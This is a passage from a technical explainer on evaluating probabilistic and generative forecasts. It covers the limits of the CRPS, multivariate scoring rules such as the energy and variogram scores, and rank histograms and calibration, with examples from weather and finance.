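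An error in the centre can also change which spread scores best. If a model's centre is always one standard deviation too high, a wider distribution gives more probability to the true outcomes, and the expected CRPS is lowest when the spread is about 1.5 times the correct one. Leutbecher and Haiden, in *A new tool to understand changes in ensemble forecast skill*, warn of this effect at ECMWF, the European weather forecasting centre. They recommend also computing the CRPS after correcting the bias, because users who subtract the bias from such a forecast are left with too much spread.

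Their tool approximates the CRPS from the bias, the size of the ensemble mean's errors after the bias is removed, and the ratio of spread to error. When ECMWF updated its forecasting system, the CRPS for temperature high above the tropics worsened by several percent. By the tool's estimate, a change in bias of less than 0.1 K accounted for 86% of the worsening, and changes in spread accounted for less than 0.1%. A difference in CRPS between two models may therefore have little to do with the shape or width of their distributions.

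### A score without a readable zero

A CRPS of zero is possible only if the input determines the outcome exactly and the model always predicts it. Otherwise the best possible score is ∫G(1 − G) dz, averaged over inputs, where G is the true conditional cumulative distribution function. For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, this equals 0.564σ. A score of 0.57 mm could come from a perfect model if σ is 1.01 mm, or from a model with 20% too little spread if σ is 1 mm. The evaluator does not know σ at any input and cannot estimate it from one outcome.

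In the coin-flip and fixed-rule worlds, the outcome is 0 or 1 and the model always gives each a 50% chance. Its CRPS is 0.25 for every pair in both worlds. This is the best possible score in the coin-flip world, whereas the best possible score in the fixed-rule world is zero. (If outcomes from similar inputs are available, they can provide an estimate of the best attainable score, subject to the smoothness assumptions.)

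A lower CRPS on the same test cases is still evidence that one model is better than another, but it does not show how much either model could still improve. If five models have nearly the same CRPS, they may all be close to p(y|x), or they may all fail to use the same useful part of the input.

The average also gives more weight to inputs with noisy outcomes. Suppose the true standard deviation is 10 mm on half of the days and 1 mm on the other half. A model that predicts the correct distribution on the noisy days but halves the standard deviation on the quiet days has an average CRPS only 0.7% above the minimum, even though its 90% intervals on the quiet days contain the true outcome only 59% of the time. Waghmare and Ziegel discuss this problem and mention a rescaled CRPS that Bolin and Wallin proposed to correct it.

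### Comparing with the pooled distribution

Forecasters often report a skill score,

skill = 1 − (model's average CRPS) / (average CRPS of the pooled distribution).

The input-blind model has a skill of zero, and a skill of 1 would require a CRPS of zero. The scores below are for the example from Gneiting and colleagues, where x is drawn from N(0,1) and the true conditional distribution is N(x,1).

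| Model's distribution | Coverage of its 90% intervals | Expected CRPS | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| N(x,1), the truth | 90% | 0.564 | 29% |
| N(x,0.8²) | 81% | 0.570 | 29% |
| N(x,0.4²) | 49% | 0.634 | 21% |
| The single value x | 0% | 0.798 | 0% |
| N(0,2), input-blind | 90% | 0.798 | 0% |

Even a perfect model has a skill of only 29%, because most of the remaining variation is noise. The third model is badly overconfident, yet it scores much better than the input-blind model, whose intervals have exactly the right coverage. Predicting where the outcome is likely to fall improves the CRPS more than getting the coverage right with intervals in the wrong place. In this example, every model centred on x with a spread between zero and the correct value scores better than the input-blind model.

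Gneiting and colleagues recommend seeking the sharpest predictions among calibrated models. The CRPS instead combines calibration and sharpness in one number, so an improvement in one can offset a defect in the other. This is sensible for choosing between two imperfect models, but a good score is not evidence of calibration.

Skill also depends on what goes into the pooled distribution. Suppose the average temperature is 20 degrees higher in summer than in winter, with a standard deviation of 5 degrees within each season. A model that predicts the season's distribution every day, regardless of that day's weather, has a skill of 56% against the distribution for the whole year and zero against separate distributions for summer and winter.

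### Splitting the score into parts

Meteorologists often split the average score to find out why it is good or bad:

average CRPS = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Uncertainty is the average CRPS of the pooled distribution. Reliability measures miscalibration, so lower values are better despite the name. Resolution measures how much the recalibrated predictions improve on the pooled distribution.

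Hersbach published the best-known method for ensembles in 2000. Arnold, Walz and colleagues (2023), in *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score*, describe how it works:

1. Sort the m members of each ensemble. The gap between members ℓ and ℓ + 1 forms bin ℓ, and the ensemble gives a probability of ℓ/m to outcomes below that bin's upper end.
2. Average the width of bin ℓ over all test cases and call the result g.
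3. Add up the parts of bin ℓ that lie above the true outcome, over all cases, and divide by the bin's total width. This share, o, estimates how often the outcome falls below the bin's midpoint.
4. Reliability is the sum over bins of g(o − ℓ/m)², with two extra terms for outcomes outside the ensemble.
5. Resolution is whatever makes the equation balance, that is, reliability + uncertainty − average CRPS.

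Leutbecher (2016), in *Ensemble Verification II*, notes that this reliability term is related to the rank histogram but not identical to it. He also warns that averaging the components for two sets of cases does not give the components for the combined set, although averaging does work for the CRPS.

Arnold and colleagues criticise the method because resolution can be negative, and can be nonzero for a model that makes the same prediction every time. Candille and Talagrand's 2005 method recalibrates each prediction by replacing it with the distribution of outcomes that followed that exact prediction. This is the natural definition, but a generative model hardly ever makes the same prediction twice. Each prediction then has a single outcome, the recalibrated version is a spike at that outcome, and their method attributes the entire score to miscalibration.

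Arnold and colleagues' own solution is to assume that outcomes tend to be higher when the model predicts higher values. They fit the recalibrated distributions under that constraint, which lets similar predictions share their outcomes. They applied the various methods to one-day rainfall forecasts for Frankfurt Airport from an ensemble of 52 members. The average CRPS was 0.75 and the uncertainty 1.21, which corresponds to a skill of 38%. The estimates of miscalibration ranged widely:

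| Method | Estimated miscalibration |
|---|---|
| Modified version of Hersbach's | 0.08 |
| Threshold by threshold | 0.16 |
| Quantile by quantile | 0.18 |
| Arnold and colleagues | 0.34 |
| Candille and Talagrand | 0.75 |

Even without the last row, the share of the score attributed to miscalibration ranges from 11% to 45% depending on the method, so an evaluator who quotes a reliability term has to say which method produced it.

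A reliability of zero would not show that q equals p under any of these methods, because they compare the outcomes with the predictions and do not use the input. In the example with N(x,1), the true distribution and the input-blind model are both perfectly calibrated in this sense. They differ only in resolution, which is 0.234 for the true distribution and zero for the input-blind model. With real data, the highest attainable resolution is unknown for the same reason that the lowest attainable CRPS is unknown.

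### Rare extremes

The CRPS is least informative about rare events, because the excess ∫(F − G)² dz squares errors in probability that are already small. Suppose it rains more than 100 mm on one day in a thousand, and the amount above 100 mm follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 20 mm. A model is exactly right up to 100 mm but never predicts more. The error in its cumulative probability is 0.001 at 100 mm and shrinks above that, so the squared error is at most one millionth and the total excess is 0.00001 mm.

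The same kind of test as before would need about 33,000 independent days to detect this, including about 33 with more than 100 mm of rain. But a single such day proves the model wrong, because the model gives such days zero probability. An evaluator who looked only at the average CRPS would miss that proof, even though there is an 80% chance of at least one such day within about 1,600 days.

A forecast can have a nearly optimal expected CRPS and still get the tail wrong. For example, a forecast could draw from the true distribution with probability 1 − ε and from a much heavier-tailed distribution with probability ε. Its excess CRPS is proportional to ε², so it can be arbitrarily small, but sufficiently extreme outcomes under the forecast will still come almost entirely from the heavier-tailed distribution. *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (2019) proves that no proper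 scoring rule can reliably separate distributions with different tails, and *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) strengthens the result.

*Extreme events evaluation using CRPS distributions* (Taillardat, Fougères and colleagues, 2019) shows that opposite errors can also be hard to tell apart. In one example, the true distribution has a heavy tail, and one forecaster doubles the extreme quantiles while another halves them. If we apply the paper's formula to the value that the outcome exceeds once in a thousand cases, the expected score is 0.67 for the first forecaster and 0.65 for the second, compared with 0.58 for the true distribution.

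One tempting remedy is to score only the days on which an extreme event happened. This favours a forecaster who predicts disaster every day, because the false alarms never count. The threshold-weighted CRPS keeps all the days and weights the thresholds instead:

∫ ( F(z) − 1{y ≤ z} )² w(z) dz.

The weight w(z) might be 1 above 100 mm and 0 below. Shahroudi and colleagues note that the weighted score is proper for any non-negative weight and strictly proper if the weight is positive everywhere. With zero weight below 100 mm, a model can predict anything there without affecting its score, so evaluators also need to report the ordinary CRPS.

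Weighting stops a model from making up for poor flood forecasts with good forecasts of drizzle, but it doesn't add extreme days to the data. In the 100 mm example, the model and the truth agree at every lower threshold, so the difference between their scores is the same with or without the weight, and the evaluator still needs about 33,000 days. Taillardat and colleagues also proved that weighted versions of the CRPS cannot guarantee that a forecast has the correct tail.

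The choice of threshold can also change the ranking of imperfect forecasters, as it did in one of Taillardat and colleagues' simulations. There, the input-blind forecaster could have overtaken a rival by reporting only the highest thresholds. An evaluator can prevent this by fixing the threshold before seeing any scores. *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (2023) argues that average scores remain useful for extremes unless one cares solely about properties such as the tail index, which describes how slowly the probability of larger and larger outcomes falls. A flood planner usually wants the probability of exceeding a particular level, and a weighted score can compare models on that probability if the record contains enough days above the level.

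## Scoring images, fields and time series

An image or a weather map has thousands of components, and the CRPS scores only one number at a time. The simplest extension is to compute the CRPS separately for each pixel, grid cell or time step and take the average. That average measures errors in each component's own distribution, but it cannot detect errors in how the components depend on each other.

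### A pair the average CRPS cannot separate

The two neighbouring rain cells from the earlier example, rescaled so that each follows N(0,1), have a true correlation of 0.9. A model that draws the cells independently still gets the distribution in each cell right, so the model and the truth both have an expected CRPS of 0.564 in each cell and on average over the two. Because the expected difference is exactly zero, more data cannot help the average CRPS distinguish the model from the truth.

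An evaluator can produce the same failure with any ensemble of maps by shuffling each pixel's values among the ensemble members, independently of the other pixels. The set of values at each pixel stays the same, so the average CRPS does not change, but every map is now a patchwork of unrelated pixels.

### Four scores for whole outcomes

The energy score replaces the absolute difference in the CRPS with the distance between two whole outcomes:

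ES(q, y) = E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X'‖.

Here X and X' are independent samples from the model for the same input, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared components. With one component, the energy score is the CRPS. It is strictly proper for distributions with finite means, so any error in q, including in the dependence between components, raises the expected score.

The variogram score compares differences between pairs of components:

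VS(q, y) = Σ over i, j of ( |yᵢ − yⱼ|^p − E|Xᵢ − Xⱼ|^p )².

The usual choices for p are 0.5, 1 and 2. Two cells that vary together differ little from each other, so a model that draws them independently predicts differences that are too large. The score is proper but not strictly proper, because a model that makes every cell five degrees too warm but is otherwise correct has the same differences, and so the same score, as a fully correct model.

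The Dawid–Sebastiani score uses only the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the model's distribution:

DS(q, y) = log det Σ + (y − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − μ).

For a normal distribution, this score is twice the logarithmic score, apart from a constant. It can detect only errors in means, variances and correlations, so it is not strictly proper either. Estimating Σ from an ensemble also requires more members than the outcome has components. For one of Schillinger and colleagues' maps, that means more than 16,384 samples per input.

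Finally, one can add up the components and compute the CRPS of the sum. This score is proper, but it detects only errors in the distribution of the sum.

The table applies all of these to the pair of rain cells. The last column gives the number of independent cases needed for 80% power in a one-sided test at the 5% level, if the evaluator computes the scores exactly and scores both distributions on the same cases.

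| Score | True distribution | Independent cells | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average CRPS | 0.564 | 0.564 | No number is enough |
| Energy score | 0.827 | 0.863 | Fewer than 10 |
| Variogram score, p = 1 | 0.145 | 1.336 | Fewer than 10 |
| Dawid–Sebastiani score | 0.339 | 2.000 | Fewer than 10 |
| CRPS of the sum | 1.100 | 1.124 | About 185 |

### Errors that cancel in a sum

The CRPS of the sum penalises the model only mildly here because the true correlation is positive. The true total has a variance of 3.8 and the model's total has a variance of 2, but the model's score is only 2% worse than the best possible one. If the true correlation were −0.9, the true total would have a variance of 0.2, and the model's score would be 53% worse than the best possible one. Koochali, Schichtel and colleagues (2022), in *Random Noise vs State-of-the-Art Probabilistic Forecasting Methods*, found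 this asymmetry in simulations. An evaluator who doesn't know the true correlations therefore can't tell how sensitive the score is.

They also tested the score on daily exchange rates for eight currencies, comparing an advanced model called GP-Copula with two deliberately naive forecasts. The first took the average of the eight latest rates and predicted that same number, plus a little noise, for every currency. The second predicted that each currency would stay at its latest rate, again with a little noise. Lower scores are better:

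| Score | GP-Copula | Same number for all | Latest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS of the sum | 0.0070 | 0.0049 | 0.0048 |
| Average CRPS | 0.0092 | 0.4425 | 0.0077 |
| Energy score | 0.0043 | 0.2037 | 0.0032 |

The first naive forecast is badly wrong for individual currencies, as the average CRPS and the energy score both show. But eight times the average of the latest rates equals their sum, so the errors cancel in the total, and the forecast beats GP-Copula on the CRPS of the sum. The second naive forecast wins on all three scores. This is weaker evidence against the scores, because exchange rates move little from day to day and this forecast may really have been better. Koochali and colleagues point out that several papers had left out the average CRPS or relied on the CRPS of the sum alone.

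### Is the energy score too weak?

In the rain example, ignoring a correlation of 0.9 raises the energy score by only 4.3%. Pinson and Tastu (2013), in *Discrimination ability of the Energy score*, argued from percentages like this that the score can hardly distinguish forecasts with different dependence. They studied normal distributions with correct means and variances. In the extreme case, where the true components are perfectly correlated and the forecast treats them as independent, the energy score rises by 7.4% for two components. This increase grows with the number of components but stays below 15%. The less extreme error of predicting a correlation of 0.4 when the truth is 0.8 raises the score by under 2%.

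Ziel and Berk (2019), in *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation*, replied that the percentage is the wrong measure. Most of the energy score comes from randomness that even the true distribution cannot predict, and the percentage depends on how large that part is. Adding 10 to every energy score in the rain example would shrink the increase from 4.3% to 0.3% without affecting any comparison between models. The relevant quantity is the average difference between two scores divided by its standard error. By that measure, the energy score detects the missing correlation in fewer than ten cases.

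Ziel and Berk repeated the earlier experiment with 512 true outcomes and 16,384 samples per forecast. When the true correlation was zero, this ratio reached about 4 for the energy score once the forecast correlation was at least 0.4 or at most −0.5. The corresponding thresholds were 0.4 and −0.4 for the Dawid–Sebastiani score, which is ideal for normal distributions, and 0.6 and −0.5 for the variogram score.

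Their other main example shows why strict propriety is useful. A household takes one shower each morning, at 6, 7 or 8 o'clock, so its electricity use spikes in exactly one of those hours. One wrong model gives each hour an independent one-in-three chance of a spike, which produces no spike on 30% of mornings and three on 4%. The average CRPS cannot distinguish this model from the truth, because each hour's distribution is correct. The Dawid–Sebastiani score cannot distinguish the truth from another wrong model, a normal distribution with the correct means and covariances. Using 32 true outcomes, the energy score distinguished both models, and five other wrong ones, from the truth. However, it needed large ensembles. For most of the wrong models, 16 samples per forecast were far too few, and some needed thousands.

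Alexander, Coulon and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules*, reached a less favourable verdict. They fitted eight statistical models to daily exchange rates, interest rates and commodity prices, with eight series in each data set. Each model in turn served as the truth and generated 5,000 outcomes per date, which they then scored against all eight. With one of the models as the truth, they counted how often a wrong model scored better than the true one on a single outcome:

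- 31–32% of the time with the variogram score at p = 0.5
- 39–42% with the energy score and with the variogram score at p = 1
- 50–54% with the variogram score at p = 2

These error rates also don't measure power. In the earlier comparison of N(0,1) and N(0,4), the logarithmic score favours the wrong model on about half of all outcomes when N(0,4) is true, yet its average favours the right one by 0.81 per outcome. Averages over 100 outcomes are a fairer test, and the energy score also did worse on those. In a closer comparison with four wrong models, the variogram scores with p = 0.5 and p = 1 sometimes ranked the wrong model most similar to the truth above the true model. The energy score sometimes ranked three of the four above the true model.

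The same study supports the objection to percentages. On average, wrong models scored 1.23 times as high as the true one by the energy score and 78 times as high by the variogram score with p = 2, yet that variogram score was the least reliable of all. Alexander and colleagues recommend p = 0.5.

### Nineteen planted errors

These experiments had at most nine components. Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts*, measured how well five scoring rules detect errors in much larger outcomes: the logarithmic score, the average CRPS, the energy score, the variogram score and the Dawid–Sebastiani score. For each kind of error, they proceeded as follows:

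1. Choose a true distribution with between 16 and 4,096 components, and a forecast that differs from it in one respect.
2. Draw one true outcome, and an ensemble of up to 16,384 samples from each of the two distributions.
3. Score the outcome against both ensembles and record the difference. Repeat this 1,000 times.
4. From the mean and variance of the differences, calculate the power of a test at the 5% level that averages over 30 true outcomes.

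They set the size of every error so that the logarithmic score, which uses the exact densities, would detect it 80% of the time. The table gives the power of the other four rules at the best ensemble size, averaged over the numbers of components. Where a score could be computed in two ways, the table shows the better one. Each range covers the errors in one group.

| Planted error (number of kinds) | Average CRPS | Energy | Variogram | Dawid–Sebastiani |
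|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, wrong mean in one component (1) | 75% | 76% | 43% | 37% |
| Normal, wrong mean in all (1) | 84% | 83% | 10% | 38% |
| Normal, wrong spread in one (2) | 40–72% | 11–28% | 66–70% | 30–53% |
| Normal, wrong spread in all (2) | 52–57% | 61–62% | 78–80% | 31–64% |
| Exponential, wrong mean in one (2) | 72–73% | 63–75% | 34–47% | 29–43% |
| Exponential, wrong mean in all (2) | 70–77% | 78% | 69% | 35–81% |
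| Wrong skewness (1) | 33% | 9% | 8% | 7% |
| Real correlations missing (3) | 8–9% | 11–27% | 21–28% | 38–52% |
| False correlations added (3) | 8–9% | 12–18% | 11–32% | 29–42% |
| One peak too few or too many (2) | 9% | 10–13% | 8–9% | 7–8% |

The average CRPS is insensitive to correlations, so its 8–9% in those rows is what chance produces when one picks the best of several ensemble sizes. Compared with that baseline, only the logarithmic score could detect a wrong number of peaks at all reliably. The Dawid–Sebastiani score was best at detecting wrong correlations, but the planted correlation errors were all in normal distributions, which suit it.

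Power varied widely between the conditions that were averaged. For wrong means, the CRPS and the energy score matched the logarithmic score when there were at most 32 components and at least 1,024 samples. Their power fell below 20% when the ensemble had fewer members than the outcome had components. For missing correlations, the Dawid–Sebastiani score reached a power of 80% only with 32 components and 16,384 samples. The energy score reached 50% only with 16 components and at least 8,192 samples. The variogram score reached 50% in only a few conditions, but its power depended less on the ensemble size and stayed at or above 20% up to 128 components.

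More true outcomes would increase a scoring rule's power. Under the normal approximation that Marcotte and colleagues use, a rule with 50% power at 30 outcomes needs about 70 to reach 80%, and a rule with 20% power at 30 outcomes needs about 290. A larger ensemble also increases power, but only up to a point.

Part of the difficulty is that the errors are small. The missing correlation between every pair of components is 0.21 with 16 components and 0.0012 with 4,096. In a separate test with 16 components and 4,096 samples, every rule except the CRPS approached 100% power as the correlation grew. The variogram and Dawid–Sebastiani scores reached high power at smaller correlations than the energy score did.

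Marcotte's group also tried a more realistic case. They trained a model on the output of a network of solar power plants and treated its forecasts, each with 9,864 numbers, as the truth. With 30 outcomes and 100 samples, the energy and variogram scores almost always detected a forecast with shuffled components, while the CRPS never did better than chance. When they instead added 0.05 to every number, the CRPS always detected the change, the energy score had a power below 20%, and the variogram score was at chance. By their calculation, an operator who relied on the shifted forecast would have lost 5.1% of profits, compared with 2.3% for the shuffled one. On air-pollution and electricity data, the energy score's power against shuffling was only about 35%.

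Published comparisons of forecasting models often fall in the unreliable range. The benchmarks that Marcotte and colleagues reviewed had 240 to 60,000 components but only 5 to 57 true outcomes, with 100 to 1,000 samples for each. One of them, on electricity use, contains 5,790 time points, but evaluators typically start test forecasts from only seven of them.

All these power figures come from comparing a flawed forecast with the true distribution. An evaluator of a real generative model does not have the true distribution and does not know the lowest attainable energy score or CRPS. The evaluator can still compare two models, and the power figures then indicate which differences between them a score is likely to miss.

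### Choosing the distance or the features

The energy score uses the ordinary distance between two maps, but other choices are possible. Kernel scores replace distance with a measure of similarity k and take the form

½ E k(X, X') − E k(X, y).

The Gaussian kernel is a common choice and makes the score strictly proper. Its value k falls from 1 towards 0 as two outcomes move apart, and the evaluator has to choose how quickly. If k falls too quickly, any two maps count as completely dissimilar, and the score hardly distinguishes one model from another.

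*Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024) describes scoring chosen features of the outcome instead. The evaluator computes a feature, such as the total rainfall in a river basin or the number of cells above 50 mm, for the true outcome and for every sample. The evaluator then compares the true value with the sampled values using a proper score, and can add up the scores over many features or places. The result is proper, because if q equals p, every feature has the correct distribution too. It is strictly proper only if the features together determine the whole distribution. The CRPS of the sum and the variogram score are both examples of scoring features this way.

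A well-chosen feature can be much more sensitive than a general score. In the planted error with 4,096 components, a correlation of only 0.0012 between every pair makes the variance of the sum almost six times as large as independence would imply. The CRPS of the sum would detect this with about 35 outcomes, nearly as few as the 30 that the logarithmic score needs. In another planted error, the missing correlations are equally small but alternate between positive and negative in a chessboard pattern. They nearly cancel in the sum, changing its variance by about 0.1%, so the CRPS of the sum would almost certainly miss the error.

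Features therefore work best when the evaluator knows which errors matter. A flood planner can score basin totals, and a grid operator can score the combined output of neighbouring wind farms. As with thresholds for extreme events, the evaluator should choose the features before seeing any scores.

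## Rank histograms and sharpness

The lowest attainable CRPS or energy score is unknown, so a single model's score does not show whether the model is right. A rank histogram has a known target, because a perfect model gives a flat histogram, apart from chance variation, whatever the true distribution is.

### Ranking the truth among the samples

To build a rank histogram for one quantity, such as the rainfall in one grid cell, an evaluator does the following:

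1. For each held-out input, draw m samples from the model.
2. Sort the samples and the true outcome together, and record the true outcome's rank, from 1 (below every sample) to m + 1 (above every sample). Break ties at random.
3. Count how often each rank occurs over all the inputs.

In the earlier example with an ensemble of 1, 2 and 6 mm, the true outcome of 3 mm has rank 3 out of 4.

A perfect model gives a flat histogram. If q = p at some input, the true outcome and the m samples are m + 1 independent draws from the same distribution, so all (m + 1)! orderings are equally likely. The true outcome has rank k in m! of them, so each rank has probability m!/(m + 1)! = 1/(m + 1). This probability does not depend on the shape of p(y|x), so it also holds over all inputs together.

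If the model supplies a cumulative distribution function F, the evaluator can instead use the PIT value F(y), the probability the model gave to outcomes no higher than the true one. If F is correct and continuous, PIT values are uniform between 0 and 1, because the chance that F(y) is at most p equals the chance that y is at most F⁻¹(p), which is p. Gneiting and Resin (2022), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, give a randomised version for distributions with jumps. For example, if the model predicts a 30% chance of no rain and the day is dry, the PIT value is a random number between 0 and 0.3.

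### Reading the shape

A U-shaped histogram usually means that the model is underdispersed, because the truth often falls outside the ensemble. A hump means too much spread, and a slope means bias. Suppose the truth is N(0,1) and the evaluator sorts the PIT values into ten equal bins, each of which should hold 10%:

- If the model predicts N(0,0.8²), the two end bins hold 15% each and the two middle bins 8% each.
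- If it predicts N(0,1.25²), the end bins hold 5% each and the middle bins 12% each.
- If it predicts N(0.5,1), the lowest bin holds 22% and the highest 4%.

In *Generative Unsupervised Downscaling of Climate Models via Domain Alignment* (2026), the rank histogram of one wind model went from a U shape to nearly flat to a hump as the amount of injected noise increased.

The usual test of flatness is the chi-square test. With n cases and k bins, each bin should hold n/k cases, and the test statistic is

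Σ over bins of (count − n/k)² / (n/k).

If a model's spread is 20% too small, the ten-bin test needs about 215 independent cases to detect it with 80% power at the 5% level, assuming exact PIT values. The CRPS comparison needed about 360 and also required the true distribution as a competitor.

Many evaluators judge flatness by eye, which is unreliable when there are few cases. With 100 cases and ten bins, a perfect model's bins hold ten cases on average, with a standard deviation of three. Heinrich (2020), in *On the number of bins in a rank histogram*, had more than 15 statisticians label 432 histograms as uniform or not. A simple rule based on the squared distance from flatness matched about four in five of their decisions. Someone using that rule on 100 cases in nine bins would wrongly reject a perfect model about a third of the time. Reducing the number of bins to five lowers that error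 rate to 5%.

Heinrich recommends at most about ten bins, and fewer for small samples. Two bins are too few because U-shaped and hump-shaped histograms would both look flat. Ensembles of different sizes can share the same bins if the evaluator converts each rank r to (r − 1 + U)/(m + 1), where m is the ensemble size and U is a random number between 0 and 1. Formal tests should still use the original ranks, because merging ranks into bins discards information.

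A chi-square test also requires the evaluator to fix the test period in advance. Allen, Ziegel and Ginsbourger (2023), in *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts*, recommend e-values for monitoring a model continuously. Before each new case, the evaluator uses the earlier ranks to estimate the probability of each rank. Once the outcome is known, the evaluator multiplies the estimated probability of the observed rank by m + 1. If nine-member ensembles have so far suggested a 20% chance of rank 10, another rank 10 gives 10 × 0.2 = 2, which doubles the evidence against flatness. The evaluator multiplies these values together across cases and can reject flatness at the 5% level as soon as the product reaches 20.

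### Four forecasters with flat histograms

A flat histogram is necessary for a perfect model but not sufficient. Hamill made this point in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* (2001), and Gneiting and colleagues built a simulation around his example. They drew 10,000 cases from the model in the earlier example, with the input (here written μ) from N(0,1) and the outcome from N(μ,1). Four forecasters made predictions:

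| Forecaster | Predicted distribution |
|---|---|
| Ideal | N(μ,1) |
| Climatological | N(0,2) |
| Unfocused | Equal mixture of N(μ,1) and N(μ+τ,1), where τ is 1 or −1 at random |
| Hamill's | N(μ+½,1), N(μ−½,1) or N(μ,1.69), chosen at random |

All four PIT histograms were essentially flat, and every forecaster's intervals had close to the right coverage:

| Forecaster | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 90% intervals | Width of 90% intervals | CRPS |
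|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 51.2% | 90.0% | 3.29 | 0.56 |
| Climatological | 51.3% | 90.7% | 4.65 | 0.78 |
| Unfocused | 50.1% | 90.1% | 3.68 | 0.63 |
| Hamill's | 50.9% | 89.5% | 3.62 | 0.61 |

The climatological forecaster is the input-blind model from earlier sections. Its histogram is flat because its samples and the true outcomes all come from the pooled distribution. (A general theorem extends this to models that use only part of the input.)

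The unfocused forecaster is wrong in every single case, but the errors for τ = 1 and τ = −1 cancel exactly. Measure outcomes relative to μ, and let Φ be the cumulative distribution function of N(0,1). When τ = 1, the PIT value is below p if the outcome is below the point z at which

½[Φ(z) + Φ(z − 1)] = p.

When τ = −1, the predicted distribution is the same but shifted down by 1, so the corresponding point is z − 1. The outcome is below these two points with probabilities Φ(z) and Φ(z − 1), which average to p.

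Hamill's forecaster is also wrong every time, but its errors cancel only approximately. The true outcome falls in the lowest tenth of the predicted distribution 21.7% of the time when the prediction is too high, 3.7% when it is too low and 4.8% when it is too wide, for an average of 10.1%. Gneiting and colleagues calculated that the share of PIT values below any p differs from p by at most 0.0032, so even 10,000 cases are too few to detect the error reliably.

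An evaluator can also average the predicted distributions over all cases and compare the result with the pooled distribution of the outcomes. This exposes two of the three impostors. The outcomes have a variance of 2, while the averaged predictions have a variance of 2.5 for the unfocused forecaster and 2.4 for Hamill's forecaster. The climatological forecaster also passes this check.

A model can also pass both checks while giving wrong probabilities. Gneiting and Resin constructed an example that one can recast as a forecast of no rain, light rain or heavy rain on three equally common types of day:

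| Type of day | Predicted chances | True chances |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50%, 25%, 25% | 50%, 10%, 40% |
| 2 | 25%, 50%, 25% | 10%, 80%, 10% |
| 3 | 25%, 25%, 50% | 40%, 10%, 50% |

Both sets of chances average to one third for each outcome, and the randomised PIT values are exactly uniform. But on days when the model predicts a 50% chance of light rain, light rain falls 80% of the time.

Auto-calibration rules this out. It requires that, among all the cases where the model predicts a particular distribution, the outcomes follow that distribution. The climatological forecaster still satisfies it, because it always predicts the same distribution and the outcomes as a whole follow that distribution.

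### Sharpness subject to calibration

The simulation supports Gneiting and colleagues' rule of maximising sharpness subject to calibration, because the rule ranks the four simulated forecasters correctly. The ideal forecaster is the sharpest, followed by Hamill's, the unfocused and the climatological. The CRPS gives the same order.

They also applied their diagnostics to 5,136 two-hour forecasts of wind speed at a wind farm in the north-western United States. A naive method, which added recent forecast errors to the latest wind speed, had a flat histogram, while a standard time-series model had a hump-shaped one. But the naive method had wider 90% intervals on average (7.51 m/s against 6.55) and a worse CRPS (1.20 against 1.12), so rejecting every model without a flat histogram would have left the worse of the two. A third method, which used measurements from nearby weather towers, had a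 flat histogram, the narrowest intervals (5.31 m/s) and the best CRPS (0.97).

The rule fails, however, if calibration means only a flat histogram. In a counterexample from the same paper, a forecaster with perfectly uniform PIT values is sharper than the truth. One version has two equally common kinds of input. The true distribution is N(0,1) for noisy inputs and N(0,0.25²) for quiet ones. The forecaster predicts:

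- for noisy inputs, an equal mixture of N(0,1) and N(0,0.5²), which has a variance of 0.625
- for quiet inputs, the same distribution shrunk to half its width, which has a variance of 0.156

The variances add up to 0.78 for the forecaster and 1.06 for the truth. To see that the PIT values are uniform, let z be the point below which the first prediction puts probability p; the corresponding point for the second prediction is z/2. The true outcome is below z with probability Φ(z) for noisy inputs, and below z/2 with probability Φ(2z) for quiet ones. These probabilities average to ½[Φ(z) + Φ(2z)], which is the first prediction's cumulative probability at z, and therefore p.

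The forecaster's 90% intervals are too narrow for noisy inputs, where they contain the outcome 81% of the time, and too wide for quiet ones, where they contain it 99% of the time. Its total variance is lower than the true distribution's because the noisy inputs contribute most of the variance. An evaluator who chose the sharpest model with a flat histogram would therefore prefer this forecaster to the true distribution. Choosing the model with the lowest expected CRPS would avoid this error, since the expected CRPS is 0.353 for the true distribution and 0.361 for the forecaster.

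Gneiting and colleagues proved that if an input-blind forecaster has uniform PIT values, its variance is at least the average variance of the true conditional distributions. They left open how strong the calibration requirement must be for such a bound to hold for other forecasters, and *On a conjectured sharpness principle for probabilistic forecasting with calibration* (2009) still described the question as open. According to *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020), Tsyplakov proved the sharpness principle for auto-calibrated forecasts in *Evaluating density forecasts* (2011).

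The sample form of the CRPS, E|X − y| − ½E|X − X'|, shows why auto-calibration is enough. If the outcomes follow the predicted distribution, y behaves like another sample, so the first term equals E|X − X'| and the expected CRPS is

½ E|X − X'|.

An auto-calibrated model's expected CRPS depends only on how spread out its predictions are. Among auto-calibrated models, the sharpest by this measure therefore also has the best expected CRPS. But generative models hardly ever repeat a prediction, so an evaluator can seldom verify auto-calibration.

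### Bent histograms from good ensembles

A bad model's histogram can be flat because its errors cancel. Measurement error in the recorded outcomes can also make a histogram uneven when the ensemble's spread is correct. Saetra, Bidlot and colleagues (2002) demonstrated this in *Effects of observation errors on the statistics for ensemble spread and reliability*, using Edward Lorenz's 1963 three-variable chaotic system. They ran 60,000 forecasts, each with 51 members and the correct spread. The histogram was almost flat when they ranked the exact truth against the ensemble. It became strongly U-shaped when they added noise to the truth with a standard deviation of 2% of the average value. Adding the same amount of noise to every ensemble member made it flat again.

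If the measurement error has half the standard deviation of the true conditional distribution, a perfect ensemble looks as if it had 11% too little spread. Saetra and colleagues found a much larger effect in ECMWF's three-day forecasts of ocean waves. More than 25% of the buoy measurements fell in the two extreme ranks, compared with about 4% expected for a perfect 51-member ensemble. After they added estimated measurement error to the members, the share fell below 10%. Measurement error in the buoy data therefore explained most of the apparent lack of spread, but not all of it. The correction depends on an accurate estimate of the measurement error, and too large an estimate can hide a real lack of spread.

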